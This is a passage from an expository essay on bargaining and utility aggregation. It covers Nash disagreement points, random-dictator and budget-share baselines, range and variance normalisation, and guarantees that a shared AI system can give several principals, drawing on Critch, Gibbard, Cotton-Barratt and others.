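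The general condition for Bob's favourite to win in this way, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive, is

p2/p1 > (L1/G1) × (G2/L2).

Here p1 and p2 are the credences in Alice's and Bob's theories. L1 is what Alice loses if the choice is Bob's favourite instead of hers, and L2 is what Bob loses in the opposite case. G1 and G2 are their gains over d from Bob's favourite. In the example, 1/99 is slightly more than 1/100. Inaction could produce a baseline like this if Alice's theory counts the result as a catastrophe and Bob's does not. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether realistic cases meet the condition, because that depends partly on the baseline.

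### What is zero for part of an agent?

Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality" applies similar reasoning within a single agent, multiplying the utilities of the agent's parts instead of adding them. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains that a product of plain utilities amounts to Nash bargaining in which every party's alternative to an agreement is worth 0. The baseline therefore depends on where each utility scale places its zero.

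In Nash's theory that zero point is arbitrary. If we add 100 to all of Alice's utilities in the sea wall example, her preferences stay the same, but the plans are now worth (110,0), (107,7) and (100,10). The products are 0, 749 and 1,000, so the rule selects Y, her least favourite plan, instead of Z. Anyone who uses the product has to explain what zero means for each part. It could mean, for example, no time for that part's projects, or the worst result the part could get. The second option has the same difficulties as the worst-outcome baseline.

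The zero point also affects whether the agent should randomise. If X and Y are the only plans, then with the original zeros a coin toss between them has a product of 5 × 5 = 25, while each plan alone has a product of 0. An agent that strictly prefers the toss to either plan violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for maximising expected utility. In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant accepts this violation and rejects the axioms. But if we add 100 to Alice's utilities, the toss has a product of 105 × 5 = 525 and Y has a product of 1,000, so the agent no longer has a reason to randomise.

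### The random dictator and honesty

The random dictator doesn't need a zero point, and if people report their own preferences, nobody can gain by lying. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considers a procedure that draws one ballot at random and carries out that voter's first choice. A ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then an honest ballot gives the voter what he or she most wants. In Gibbard's terms, this makes the procedure strategy-proof.

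Gibbard nevertheless calls this procedure unattractive, and proves that the alternatives are not much better. He considers procedures in which voters rank at least three options and the rankings determine each option's probability. If such a procedure is strategy-proof and never selects an option that everyone ranks below another, it must be a lottery over dictators. If it also never produces a lottery when everyone would prefer a different one, the same voter must always be the dictator.

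The sea wall example shows why the last requirement is so strict. The random dictator gives Alice and Bob 5 each on average, while Z gives them 7 each for certain. Bargaining from the random-dictator point avoids this loss, but Gibbard's result suggests that it will also give people some incentive to misreport their preferences. His theorem covers only procedures based on rankings, whereas the Nash solution uses utilities. He reports a related result by Richard Zeckhauser that does not have this restriction but relies on a special definition of dictatorship.

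A fourth plan shows how someone can exploit the baseline. Plan W would divert the sea onto Bob's land, giving Alice 10 and Bob −20. At first Alice slightly prefers X to W. If she comes to slightly prefer W, the random dictator would carry out W half of the time, so d moves from (5,5) to about (5,−5) and the Nash solution moves from (7,7) to about (8.6,3.3). If W instead gave Bob about −33, the Nash solution would give Alice 10 and Bob 0.

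Alice can also get this result by lying about which plan she prefers. If the lottery were the whole procedure, the lie would leave her slightly worse off, since she would get W when she preferred X. When the lottery is only a baseline, it never takes place, so the lie does her no harm. The worst-outcome baseline is even easier to exploit in this case. It moves to (0,−20), which moves the solution to about (9.3,1.7).

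If Alice really prefers W, then W passes the counterfactual test for threats, so the test does not protect Bob. The designer could restrict the lottery to plans that leave the other party above some minimum. The random-dictator point that ROSE points improve on has this restriction, but its minimum comes from an existing disagreement point. If there is none, the designer must first stipulate another baseline.

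Ties cause a related difficulty. If Alice is indifferent between X and W, the random-dictator point could be (5,5), (5,−5) or anything in between, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set this case aside. Choosing the tied plan that is better for Bob gives a definite baseline, but it still jumps as soon as Alice slightly prefers W. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) shows that no method of handling ties preserves both efficiency and even a much weaker version of strategy-proofness.

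In the extreme case, a theory ranks all outcomes equally. Its gain over any baseline is then always 0, so the Nash product is 0 for every option and the rule gives almost no guidance. Greaves lists this as an open problem. One could ignore such a theory, but a theory on which the options differ only slightly would still count in full, because the Nash solution does not depend on the units used for each theory's values.

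### Giving each theory part of the budget

When the decision is how to spend money, another baseline is possible. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines that a representative of each theory receives a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this into the Moral Marketplace Theory. The disagreement point is the result if each representative spends their share on the cause that is best according to their theory. The representatives can then trade from that point.

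Kaczmarek and colleagues want to justify a common intuition about charity. They think that if Jane is torn between deworming pills for distant children and local soup kitchens, she should split her money in proportion to her credences. They note that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy also divided resources among several "worldviews", which combine moral positions with views about uncertain facts.

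The representatives in Jane's case have nothing to trade, so the baseline is again the final answer. They would trade if their favourite causes conflicted. Suppose Jane has equal credence in a theory that favours creating happy people and one that opposes creating anyone. Giving everything to a fertility charity is worth (10,−10) under the two theories, and giving everything to a contraception charity is worth (−10,10). Splitting the money evenly is worth (0,0). Spending it all on bed nets against malaria is worth (3,3), so this is the Nash solution.

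A baseline of zero spending on each cause gives different results in some cases. If the value of each cause rises in proportion to spending, the weighted Nash solution from zero also divides the money by credence. But suppose Alice's cause has constant returns, while the value of Bob's cause is the square root of its funding. With equal credences, the solution from zero gives Bob's cause only a third of the money, as in the earlier example of risk aversion. Bob's representative would rather keep half the budget and make no deal.

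Budget shares protect Bob's cause but leave less room for compromise. If two representatives have equal budgets and all returns are constant, they will both prefer a joint project only if each values a dollar spent on it more than half as much as a dollar spent on their favourite. When each worldview has a cause that suits it very well, few joint projects will meet this condition.

Some decisions cannot be divided in this way. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flood that threatens giraffes in one mineshaft and canaries in another. Two theories disagree about which shaft to block, and using half of the bricks on each would kill all the animals. For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues replace the budget shares with lottery tickets, which makes the baseline a random dictator again. In the flood example, both theories rank blocking neither shaft above the lottery, so the representatives agree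 to block neither.

Alice can exploit a budget-share baseline much as she can exploit a random-dictator baseline. If she and Bob could each spend half of the money on a sea wall plan, and the effects were proportional to spending, her preference for W would again produce a baseline of about (5,−5). Using budget shares also assumes much of what the theory is supposed to establish. Jane ends up dividing her money by credence because the model first divides it that way. The bargaining that follows gives no independent reason to believe that a 40% credence entitles a theory to 40% of the money.

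### Is "doing nothing" well defined?

Inaction seems to need the least justification as a baseline, since it describes what happens if nobody makes a choice. But for an agent that is always acting, inaction can mean several things. It could mean that the trustee stops all work on the wall, which leads to (0,−10), or continues yesterday's repairs, which preserves (6,1). It could also mean that the trustee never took the job, in which case someone else might have looked after the wall better or worse. These three baselines resemble the ones philosophers use to distinguish threats from offers. The length of time also matters, because the wall comes down after a year without repairs, though a day without them may do no harm.

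Governments face the same ambiguity when a legislature fails to pass a budget. In Spain, the previous year's budget continues automatically, while in the United States many federal offices close until Congress approves new spending. In both countries, a rule chosen earlier determines what happens.

Continuing the present policy is the easiest version to observe, but it makes the baseline depend on past decisions. Suppose the trustee starts from (6,1) and reaches (7.8,5.2). This new status quo is on the Pareto frontier, so later talks about the same plans cannot move away from it. Even if it turns out that Alice got her original 6 through a clerical error, she keeps the advantage it gave her.

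Moral theories may also disagree about what counts as doing nothing. A bystander who leaves the trolley alone may be doing nothing, but it is less clear that a driver who stays on the same track is. A designer who decides what counts may already be siding with one of the theories. With human principals, at least part of the baseline comes from outside the model, because people who can leave will compare the result with what they would actually get elsewhere.

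## Does putting utilities on a common scale remove the need for a baseline?

Instead of bargaining, one can convert each party's utilities to a common unit and choose the option with the largest sum. This seems to remove the need for a baseline, because the choice depends on the units but not on where each party's zero is set. In the sea wall example, adding 100 to all of Alice's utilities changed which plan had the largest product, but it raises every sum by 100, so the plan with the largest sum stays the same.

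The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a society must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities if its preferences and theirs satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and it is indifferent whenever all its members are. Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, point out that this result does not determine the weights. A planner could give less weight to people with supposedly bad taste, or more to people whose preferences are unusual.

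### Equal ranges

Range normalisation sets each party's worst option to 0 and best option to 1:

r_i(x) = (u_i(x) − min u_i) / (max u_i − min u_i).

Relative utilitarianism chooses the option with the largest sum of these numbers. In *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), Dhillon and Mertens derive it by weakening the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. One of those conditions has the same name as Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it instead requires society's ranking of the available options to depend only on people's preferences among those options. Dhillon and Mertens relax it because measuring how strongly Alice prefers one option to another requires seeing how she compares both with other options.

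Börgers and Choo reach the same rule from simpler axioms, for three or more people and many options. They consider the rate at which a planner trades a higher chance of Alice's best outcome, instead of her worst, against the same change for Bob. They require this rate to depend only on Alice's and Bob's preferences, so neither can get extra weight for differing from the rest of society. They also require the rate to stay the same when people change their minds about redundant options, which everyone considers equivalent to some lottery over the others. Each person's weight then can't depend on their preferences, and treating people symmetrically makes the weights equal.

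### Equal variances

Equal ranges can still give parties very unequal influence. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) describe Sophie, who could lie to a murderer to save her family. She has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% credence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. The second theory sorts almost all options into permissible and impermissible. Range normalisation makes the difference between lying and telling the truth on the second theory as large as the difference between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives on the first. It therefore implies that Sophie should tell the truth, even if her credence in the second theory is only 0.000001%.

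Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead divide by the standard deviation σ_i, which measures how widely a party's utilities vary around their mean m_i:

v_i(x) = (u_i(x) − m_i) / σ_i.

This gives every party's utilities a variance of 1. A theory that splits most options between two extremes has a large standard deviation relative to its range, so it gets less influence than under range normalisation.

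The main argument for variance normalisation is that theories with equal credence should have equal influence. A theory that values all options equally has no influence on the choice. If we treat a theory's values for n options as the coordinates of a point in n-dimensional space, the theories with no influence lie on a straight line. A theory's ordinary (Euclidean) distance from this line is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with the same variance are equally far from having no influence. But other ways of measuring distance give different results. If distance means the largest difference on any coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation.

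Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also compare theories to voters. Suppose a tiny increase in credence should do the same amount of good, measured on the common scale, for whichever theory receives it. Under some assumptions about which theories and choices are likely, only variance normalisation achieves this. If one counts only the chance of changing the decision, not how much the change matters, the argument instead supports equalising the average difference between two options.

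### The exchange rate in the Nash solution

Bargaining also sets an exchange rate between utilities, but it derives the rate from the baseline. Let x* be the Nash solution and y any other feasible outcome. If we move slightly from x* towards y, the logarithm of the Nash product changes at the rate

(u1(y) − u1(x*))/(u1(x*) − d1) + (u2(y) − u2(x*))/(u2(x*) − d2).

This can't be positive, because the product would then rise. The Nash solution x* therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each party's weight is

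w_i = 1/(u_i(x*) − d_i).

A party that gains little over the baseline gets a large weight. In the sea wall example, plans X, Z and Y give Alice and Bob (10,0), (7,7) and (0,10). With the random-dictator baseline of (5,5), the solution is Z and both parties gain 2, so their weights are equal. With the status quo of (6,1) as the baseline, Alice gains about 1.8 and Bob about 4.2, so one unit for Alice counts as much as 7/3 units for Bob.

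These weights can't replace the baseline, because calculating them requires already knowing the solution. They may also leave a tie. At a rate of 7/3, plans X and Z and every lottery between them have the same weighted sum. The status quo and inaction baselines both imply this rate, but they select different lotteries.

*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions as "collective normalisations", whereas range and variance normalisation set each party's scale without using the other parties' utilities.

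### An option that nobody would choose

Range and variance normalisation don't need a disagreement point, but they do need a set of options on which to measure the range or variance. Suppose someone adds plan V, which gives Alice 0 and Bob −90. Both prefer plan Z, so V should never be chosen. The table shows the range-normalised sums, with Alice's part first.

| Plan | Utilities | Sum without V | Sum with V |
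|---|---|---|---|
| X | (10,0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Z | (7,7) | 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4 | 0.7 + 0.97 = 1.67 |
| Y | (0,10) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| V | (0,−90) | not available | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Adding V widens Bob's range from 10 to 100. The 7 units he gains from Z over X now count for 0.07, while the 3 units Alice loses still count for 0.3, so the rule picks X. Any added plan that gives Bob less than about −13.3 has this effect if Alice's range stays the same. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) says Arrow called range normalisation "extremely unsatisfactory" because it responds to options like V.

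Alice therefore benefits from getting V onto the list, even without threatening to carry it out. Bob, in turn, has a reason to hide how much he fears V. If he claimed that V would give him 0, his range would return to 10 and the rule would pick Z.

A worst-outcome baseline has the same weakness. With V available, the baseline moves to (0,−90), and the Nash solution moves to X. In the grant-making example from the previous section, adding the migraine research also changes the choice under range normalisation to cash transfers.

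### How much should each option count?

Variance normalisation also needs a measure over options, which sets how much each option counts in the mean and variance. If all four plans count equally, Bob's standard deviation is about 9.5 times Alice's, and the rule picks X. If V instead has a weight of 0.5% and the other three plans share the rest equally, one unit for Alice counts as much as about 1.9 units for Bob, and the rule picks Z. If V's weight is 1%, that figure rises to about 2.5, and the rule picks X. Range normalisation ignores these weights, so V affects it just as much however unlikely V is.

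Equal weights aren't neutral either, because splitting V into two slightly different versions would raise their combined weight from 25% to 40%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest using the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities the person would assign to options before learning anything. If the person used current probabilities instead, the exchange rate would change with experience, and they might choose an option knowing they would later wish they had chosen another. But different people can have different priors, so combining Alice's and Bob's utilities requires choosing one prior for both.

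### Fixing the options in advance

One reply to the problem of plan V is to set the scale once, using a broad set of possible options instead of those currently available. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue that this lets a theory treat some decisions as more important than others and keeps the recommendations from forming cycles. Suppose a person has the following credences in three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
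|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 40% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 30% | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| T | 30% | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only two options are available, any method that rescales utilities separately for each decision preserves only each theory's ranking of the two. It therefore recommends B over A (backed by 70% of the credence), C over B (70%), and A over C (60%).

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) consider rules that satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, respect unanimous preferences and treat people symmetrically. They show that no such rule satisfies both Arrow's independence condition and menu independence, which requires the ranking of two options to stay the same when others are removed. Range normalisation satisfies Arrow's condition if the range covers only the available options, but satisfies menu independence instead if the range covers all possible options.

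An example from David Pearce supports using the broader set of outcomes. Four children each get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while a fifth child dies under x and is cured under y. If only x and y set the scale, x wins by four to one. If the scale also includes possible outcomes in which each of the other children dies, one extra toy counts for almost nothing and y wins.

Peitler and Schlag also apply the method to a shop that charges students $20 and adults $35, or everyone $30 if the law forbids separate prices. The next table compares the two policies by total consumer surplus, which is what customers are willing to pay minus what they do pay. It also gives the sum of one student's and one adult's utility on two range-normalised scales.

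| Measure | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Total consumer surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Range over all prices from cost upwards | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Range over these two policies | 1 | 1 |

If there are equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices rank higher on the broad scale, the two policies tie on the narrow scale, and a single price gives more total surplus. The broad scale has natural limits in this market, since the best price for customers equals cost and the worst is so high that nobody buys.

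The sea wall has no such obvious limits. The trustee would have to decide whether flooding Bob's land counts as a possible plan if nobody has proposed it. Dhillon and Mertens want a set broad enough to include everyone's best and worst alternatives. If everyone's worst alternative is death, people who fear death more will have less say in ordinary decisions, just as Bob loses influence when V is included. Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can choose the reference set can justify almost any decision. Fixing the set in advance therefore helps only if the person who fixes it can't predict or doesn't care whom it will favour.

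### Leaving out some of the options

Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range only over the Pareto frontier, so V, which isn't on the frontier, has no effect. They derive this scale from axioms that include a limited form of independence. If removing options doesn't change any person's best or worst option on the frontier, it must not change the differences in social value between the remaining options. This scale doesn't require a disagreement point, but each person's worst option on the frontier still sets the bottom of their scale.

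Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note that variance normalisation can also be based on the frontier. They consider this roughly as good a remedy as calculating a bargaining baseline from the frontier.

However, the remedy excludes only options that are no better for anyone. Suppose V gave Alice 10.1 instead of 0. It would be her favourite plan and therefore on the frontier, so Bob's range would again be 100 and the rule would pick X. If V gave her exactly 10, X would be just as good for her and better for Bob, so V would drop out and the rule would pick Z. A tiny change in Alice's preferences can reduce Bob's payoff from 7 to 0.

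The designer could also exclude every option, including lotteries, that leaves someone below a minimum. If the minimum is 0 for both parties, V no longer matters and their units count equally. If the minimum is the status quo of (6,1), one unit for Alice counts as much as 1.8 units for Bob. This remedy assumes the designer can justify the minimum, which is itself a baseline.

### Comparing utilities directly

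A designer can avoid reference options by claiming that one unit of Alice's utility matters as much as one unit of Bob's. The sums for X, Z and Y are then 10, 14 and 10, and V can't change them. The claim requires evidence or a moral judgement about how much the outcomes matter to each person, which preferences alone don't provide.

Such comparisons are harder to defend for moral theories. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the average. If we assume the two theories agree on the stakes in a world with one person, total utilitarianism will determine almost every real choice that affects population size, even when the decision-maker has much more credence in average utilitarianism. Average utilitarianism will determine those choices instead if we assume the theories agree in a world with an enormous population. The comparison therefore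 depends on a reference case, much as normalisation depends on reference options.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish several purposes a common scale could serve. It could describe how utilities really compare, or limit a party's influence for the sake of fairness even if that party has more at stake. It could also provide a workable compromise when there is no fact about how the utilities compare. An argument that equal variances are fair doesn't show that the parties have equal amounts at stake.

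Even if the comparison is correct, someone may reject the result. Suppose Alice could get 8 by leaving the project. Plan Z has the largest sum but gives her only 7, so she would refuse it unless Bob could compensate her or someone could compel her to stay. If they can't make payments but can use lotteries, the largest sum she would accept comes from a lottery between X and Z that gives her 8 and Bob about 4.7 on average. Her fallback still limits which agreements are possible, even though it no longer affects the exchange rate.

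## What can an AI system guarantee to each of several principals?

An AI system's principals are the people or organisations it acts for. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) gives the examples of a couple who buy one domestic robot and two nations that might deploy a very powerful system together. Unlike moral theories, these principals can refuse to share. A natural promise to them is that nobody will do worse by sharing the system than without it. This condition is individual rationality, where the disagreement point d is what each principal would get without the shared system.

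### What would the principals have without it?

Suppose Alice and Bob each run a company. "Without it" could mean that neither has an AI system, that each has their own, or that only one has a system and uses it against the other. Say they get 10 each with no systems and 30 each with separate systems. If only one has a system, its owner gets 50 and the other gets 0. The shared system can follow one of three policies, which give Alice and Bob (95,15), (75,31) or (55,50).

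All three policies leave both companies better off than having no systems at all. If the promise is that each will do at least as well as with separate systems, (95,15) breaks it, because Bob could get 30 on his own. A promise that Bob will do no worse than he would as the target of Alice's system is worthless to him, since it allows him to get nothing. If Alice and Bob each expect to be the sole owner, only (55,50) gives both of them the 50 they would hope for. If sole ownership were worth 60, no policy could satisfy them both.

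Critch expects principals who can't agree to fall back on separate systems. For nations, this could mean an arms race that leaves each side less time to make its system safe. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) also mentions milder cases, such as a team choosing between shared office software and a personal assistant for each member. A personal assistant does little harm to colleagues, so its value to each member is a plausible disagreement point d. In an arms race, d depends on what each side would do to the other, and either side could threaten an attack that would hurt itself too, as in the burn game. If the race left both sides with 5, the promise would be easier to keep but worth less to them.

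### A floor or a zero point

A rule can use the disagreement point d as a floor, excluding any policy that gives someone less, or as the zero point for measuring gains. If the fallback is separate systems, d is (30,30).

| Policy (Alice, Bob) | Sum | Gains over d | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| (95,15) | 110 | 65 and −15 | excluded |
| (75,31) | 106 | 45 and 1 | 45 |
| (55,50) | 105 | 25 and 20 | 500 |

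The plain sum selects (95,15). Adding a floor of 30 changes the choice to (75,31), which gives Bob one unit more than he was promised. The Nash product selects (55,50) because it also accounts for how much each principal gains.

If the system can use lotteries, maximizing the sum subject to a floor selects (95,15) with probability 4/7 and (55,50) with probability 3/7. Alice then gets about 77.9 on average and Bob gets exactly 30, which is no more than he would get without sharing. Maximizing the Nash product still selects (55,50) with certainty.

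A floor changes the outcome only if it excludes the policy that the rule would otherwise choose. If Alice's own system were worth 50 to her instead of 30, the sum with a floor would still select (75,31). If Bob's were worth 32 to him, that policy would fall below his floor, and he would get 50 instead of 31. Bob therefore has a reason to exaggerate the value of his own system, and Critch notes that principals may overstate their alternatives.

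Critch also points out that choosing weights for the principals may not be enough to keep the promise, because outcomes can tie under those weights. If one unit for Bob counts as much as 8/7 units for Alice, (95,15) and (55,50) tie, but a lottery between them gives Bob at least 30 only if the chance of (95,15) is at most 4/7. Critch leaves this as an open problem and suggests changing the utilities slightly to curve the frontier, so that each set of weights selects a single point.

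### When should an alternative be only a floor?

In *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats*, a Brown University working paper, Ray and Vohra (2024) distinguish two things that the disagreement point d can represent: what a person receives while no arrangement is in place, and an outside option, which the person can take only by abandoning the talks. They report that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued in 1989 that an outside option should matter only if it is better than the deal on offer, because otherwise a threat to leave is not credible.

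Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing 100 with transferable utility, and both get nothing while they talk. Alice's outside option has the following effects.

| Alice's outside option | Division if it is her zero point | Division if it is her floor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | (60,40) | (50,50) |
| 60 | (80,20) | (60,40) |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton supported treating the fallback as a floor, using experiments and a model in which the parties take turns making offers. But Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky had shown in 1986 that the fallback becomes the zero point if a chance event may end the talks and leave both parties with it. In talks over a shared AI system, if Alice already runs her own system, its value belongs in her zero point. If she would have to give up on sharing before she could build one, its value is better treated as a floor.

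Ray and Vohra's solution allows either treatment for individuals, but an axiom about scaling up payoffs makes it use groups' alternatives only as floors. The axiom applies when a rule chooses one of two options that no group would reject. With what groups could get by leaving held fixed, there must be some way to increase everyone's payoffs in both options, each person's by their own factor, so that the rule still chooses the same option.

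Suppose Alice and Bob could get 2 between them without Carol, so a rule subtracts 1 from each of their payoffs before multiplying all three. The options (3,3,1) and (2,2,4) then tie, because 2 × 2 × 1 = 1 × 1 × 4. If all payoffs double, the products become 50 and 72, so (3,3,1) loses. It also loses if all payoffs grow by any other common factor, so the rule violates the axiom. Ray and Vohra consider the axiom weak because it matters only when two options tie, but together with standard conditions it rules out subtracting what groups could get.

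### Guarantees to groups

With three or more principals, a promise to each individual may not keep everyone in the arrangement. In an example from Ray and Vohra, Alice, Bob and Carol can produce 1 together, Alice and Bob can produce 0.8 without Carol, and any other group produces nothing. The ordinary Nash solution gives each person a third. Each gets more than they would alone, but Alice and Bob together get only two thirds, so they would do better to build a system without Carol.

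One remedy is to require that every group get at least what it could produce alone. Economists call the set of divisions that meet this condition the core. Within the core, the division (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has the largest product, so the guarantee to Alice and Bob reduces Carol's share by more than a third.

In Ray and Vohra's solution, Alice and Bob would use the same bargaining rule if they left, and would get 0.4 each. They therefore leave only if both currently have less than that. Giving one of them 0.4 is enough to stop them, so the solution is (0.4,0.3,0.3) or (0.3,0.4,0.3). This protection is weaker because at (0.4,0.3,0.3), Alice and Bob have 0.7 between them and could both gain by leaving if they agreed on a split such as 0.45 and 0.35.

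Sometimes no division can satisfy every group. If any two of the three people could produce 0.8 and all three together could produce only 1, each pair would need to receive at least 0.8. Since each person belongs to two pairs, the three payoffs would have to total at least 1.2, which is more than the 1 available. Ray and Vohra's weaker condition still has a solution, which gives two people 0.4 each and the third 0.2. They prove that, with transferable utility, a solution exists whenever merging separate groups never reduces the total they can produce.

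### When the principals have different beliefs

So far, the principals have agreed on what each policy would give them, but Critch studies a robot whose principals have different beliefs about the world. In his example, the robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

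Splitting the cake gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which works like a bet. A robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights cannot follow it. With equal weights, it always splits the cake, because 20 + 20 is more than 30. It gives Alice the whole cake only if her weight is at least twice Bob's, and with those weights it never gives Bob the whole cake.

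Critch's theorem describes every efficient policy for such principals. Let P1(o) and P2(o) be the probabilities that Alice's and Bob's beliefs gave to the robot's observations o, given its actions. After observing o, the robot must maximise

w1 · P1(o) · E1[U1 | o] + w2 · P2(o) · E2[U2 | o].

Here w1 and w2 are the starting weights, and E1 and E2 are expectations under each principal's own beliefs. The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximises a weighted sum of the principals' initial expected utilities. Each principal's expected utility is a sum over the possible observations, in which the utility they expect after each observation is multiplied by the probability they assign to that observation. The robot can therefore choose the best action after each observation separately, multiplying each principal's starting weight by the probability that principal assigns to the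 observation. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's.

A guarantee that holds in expectation at the start can fail later. Suppose Alice and Bob could each get 15 elsewhere. Both expect 27 when they agree to share, but one of them will end up with nothing. Critch and Russell therefore say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful only if the principals remain willing to uphold them after their implicit bets are settled.

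The robot could instead guarantee each of them 15 after it sees the colour. When the cake looks red, it would give Alice the whole cake a quarter of the time and split it otherwise, which gives her 22.5 on average and Bob 15. It would do the reverse when the cake looks green. Before the robot sees the colour, each of them expects 21.75, which is less than 27 but more than an equal split would give them.

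It also matters whose beliefs the guarantee uses. The bet always produces 30 in total, compared with 40 from an equal split. Someone who thinks the two colours are equally likely would expect Alice and Bob to get 15 each from the bet, instead of the 20 each they would get from an equal split. The bet looks good to both only because they disagree, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Critch assumes that each knows the other's beliefs and still sees no reason to change their own. If Bob had better information, Alice might benefit from giving up some of her weight in exchange for it.

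### Testing shifting weights

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind. It moved around a grid with two goals, one for each principal. The first, whom we can call Alice, believed that every move would succeed. The second, Bob, believed that the ground was slippery, so each move would fail with probability 0.2.

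In one run, Alice was right. The agent first headed for Bob's goal, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards hers. Under Bob's beliefs, eight straight successes had a probability of about 17%, so Alice's weight relative to his had grown about sixfold. In the other run, the ground was slippery and the first move failed. Alice had considered a failed move impossible, so her weight fell to zero and could never recover, because the weights change only by multiplication.

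Desai and colleagues also ran 100 simulations from each position to estimate how the losing principal would judge the agent during each run. Bob's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from his goal, then fell sharply. Alice's fell after the first move. Desai and colleagues suggest that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation at such moments. The experiment shows when this temptation would arise, but its principals could not leave, so it does not show whether people would give in.

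In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to learn. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to several people, and considered robots that maximise either the sum of the people's payoffs or the lowest payoff. Neither objective includes a disagreement point. In the example of the two companies, maximising the sum would select (95,15), and maximising the lowest payoff would select (55,50) even if Alice could get 60 on her own.

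These papers focus on people who mislead the robot about their preferences. A second paper with the same main title, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), proposes that the robot learn from work that affects the people who do it, so that they lose something by misleading the robot. These people keep what they earn from the work, but the robot may then do much more for one of them than for the others.

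### Which baselines do recent methods use?

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the disagreement point as a fallback for each agent that a designer must specify but usually leaves implicit. Recent methods that apply Nash's ideas to training or steering AI models use several different fallbacks, often chosen for mathematical or computational reasons.

In some of these methods, the bargainers are training objectives instead of people. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) explains that Navon and colleagues (2022) treated the tasks a model learns as bargainers and an unchanged model as the disagreement point. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies this method, Nash-MTL, to language models with several reward functions. At each training step, an objective's weight is roughly the reciprocal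 of its gain from that step, as in the Nash solution.

If each objective represented a principal, this baseline would guarantee that no small training step leaves any principal worse off than they are under the current model. The guarantee is only approximate, because the method estimates the gains from samples and limits the weights to keep training stable. It also doesn't cover what a principal could get from a separate model. As with a status-quo baseline, whatever a principal has gained so far becomes part of their fallback for the next step.

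*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) has the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then uses their losses there as the disagreement levels for bargaining. Training continues from the same point, which makes the switch from competing to bargaining more stable. That stability is a good reason to use the equilibrium when the bargainers are objectives, but it would not show that people are entitled to what they would get by competing.

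*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) comes closer to negotiation between people. It steers a generative model towards the Nash solution, measuring gains from each stakeholder's disagreement point. The motivation is that models trained on human negotiations reproduce deals well below the Pareto frontier, along with the differences in power behind them. Moving a poor proposal out to the frontier along the line from the disagreement point d does not solve this. If d is (30,30), the proposals (31,30) and (30,31) are almost identical but end up at opposite ends of the frontier. The Nash solution avoids this problem, but any difference in power that affects d still affects the result.

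### Nash welfare measured from zero

Some other methods also multiply plain utilities, as geometric rationality does. Economists call this product Nash welfare. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), a language model writes a statement for people with different opinions, using the lottery over possible statements that maximises the product of their expected utilities. A group of k out of n people is entitled to choose the statement with probability k/n. The method is justified by a guarantee that no group can do better by using this right and getting nothing the rest of the time.

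Suppose four of ten people could choose a lottery q with probability 40%, leaving all four at least as well off as they are now and one strictly better off. Each of the four would then value q at 2.5 times their current utility or more, and one would value it at strictly more than that, so their ratios of utility under q to current utility would add up to more than 10. If no utility is negative, adding the other six people's ratios cannot lower this total. But when the current outcome maximizes the product of all ten utilities, the ten ratios can add up to at most 10, because otherwise a small shift towards q would raise the product. The four therefore have no such lottery.

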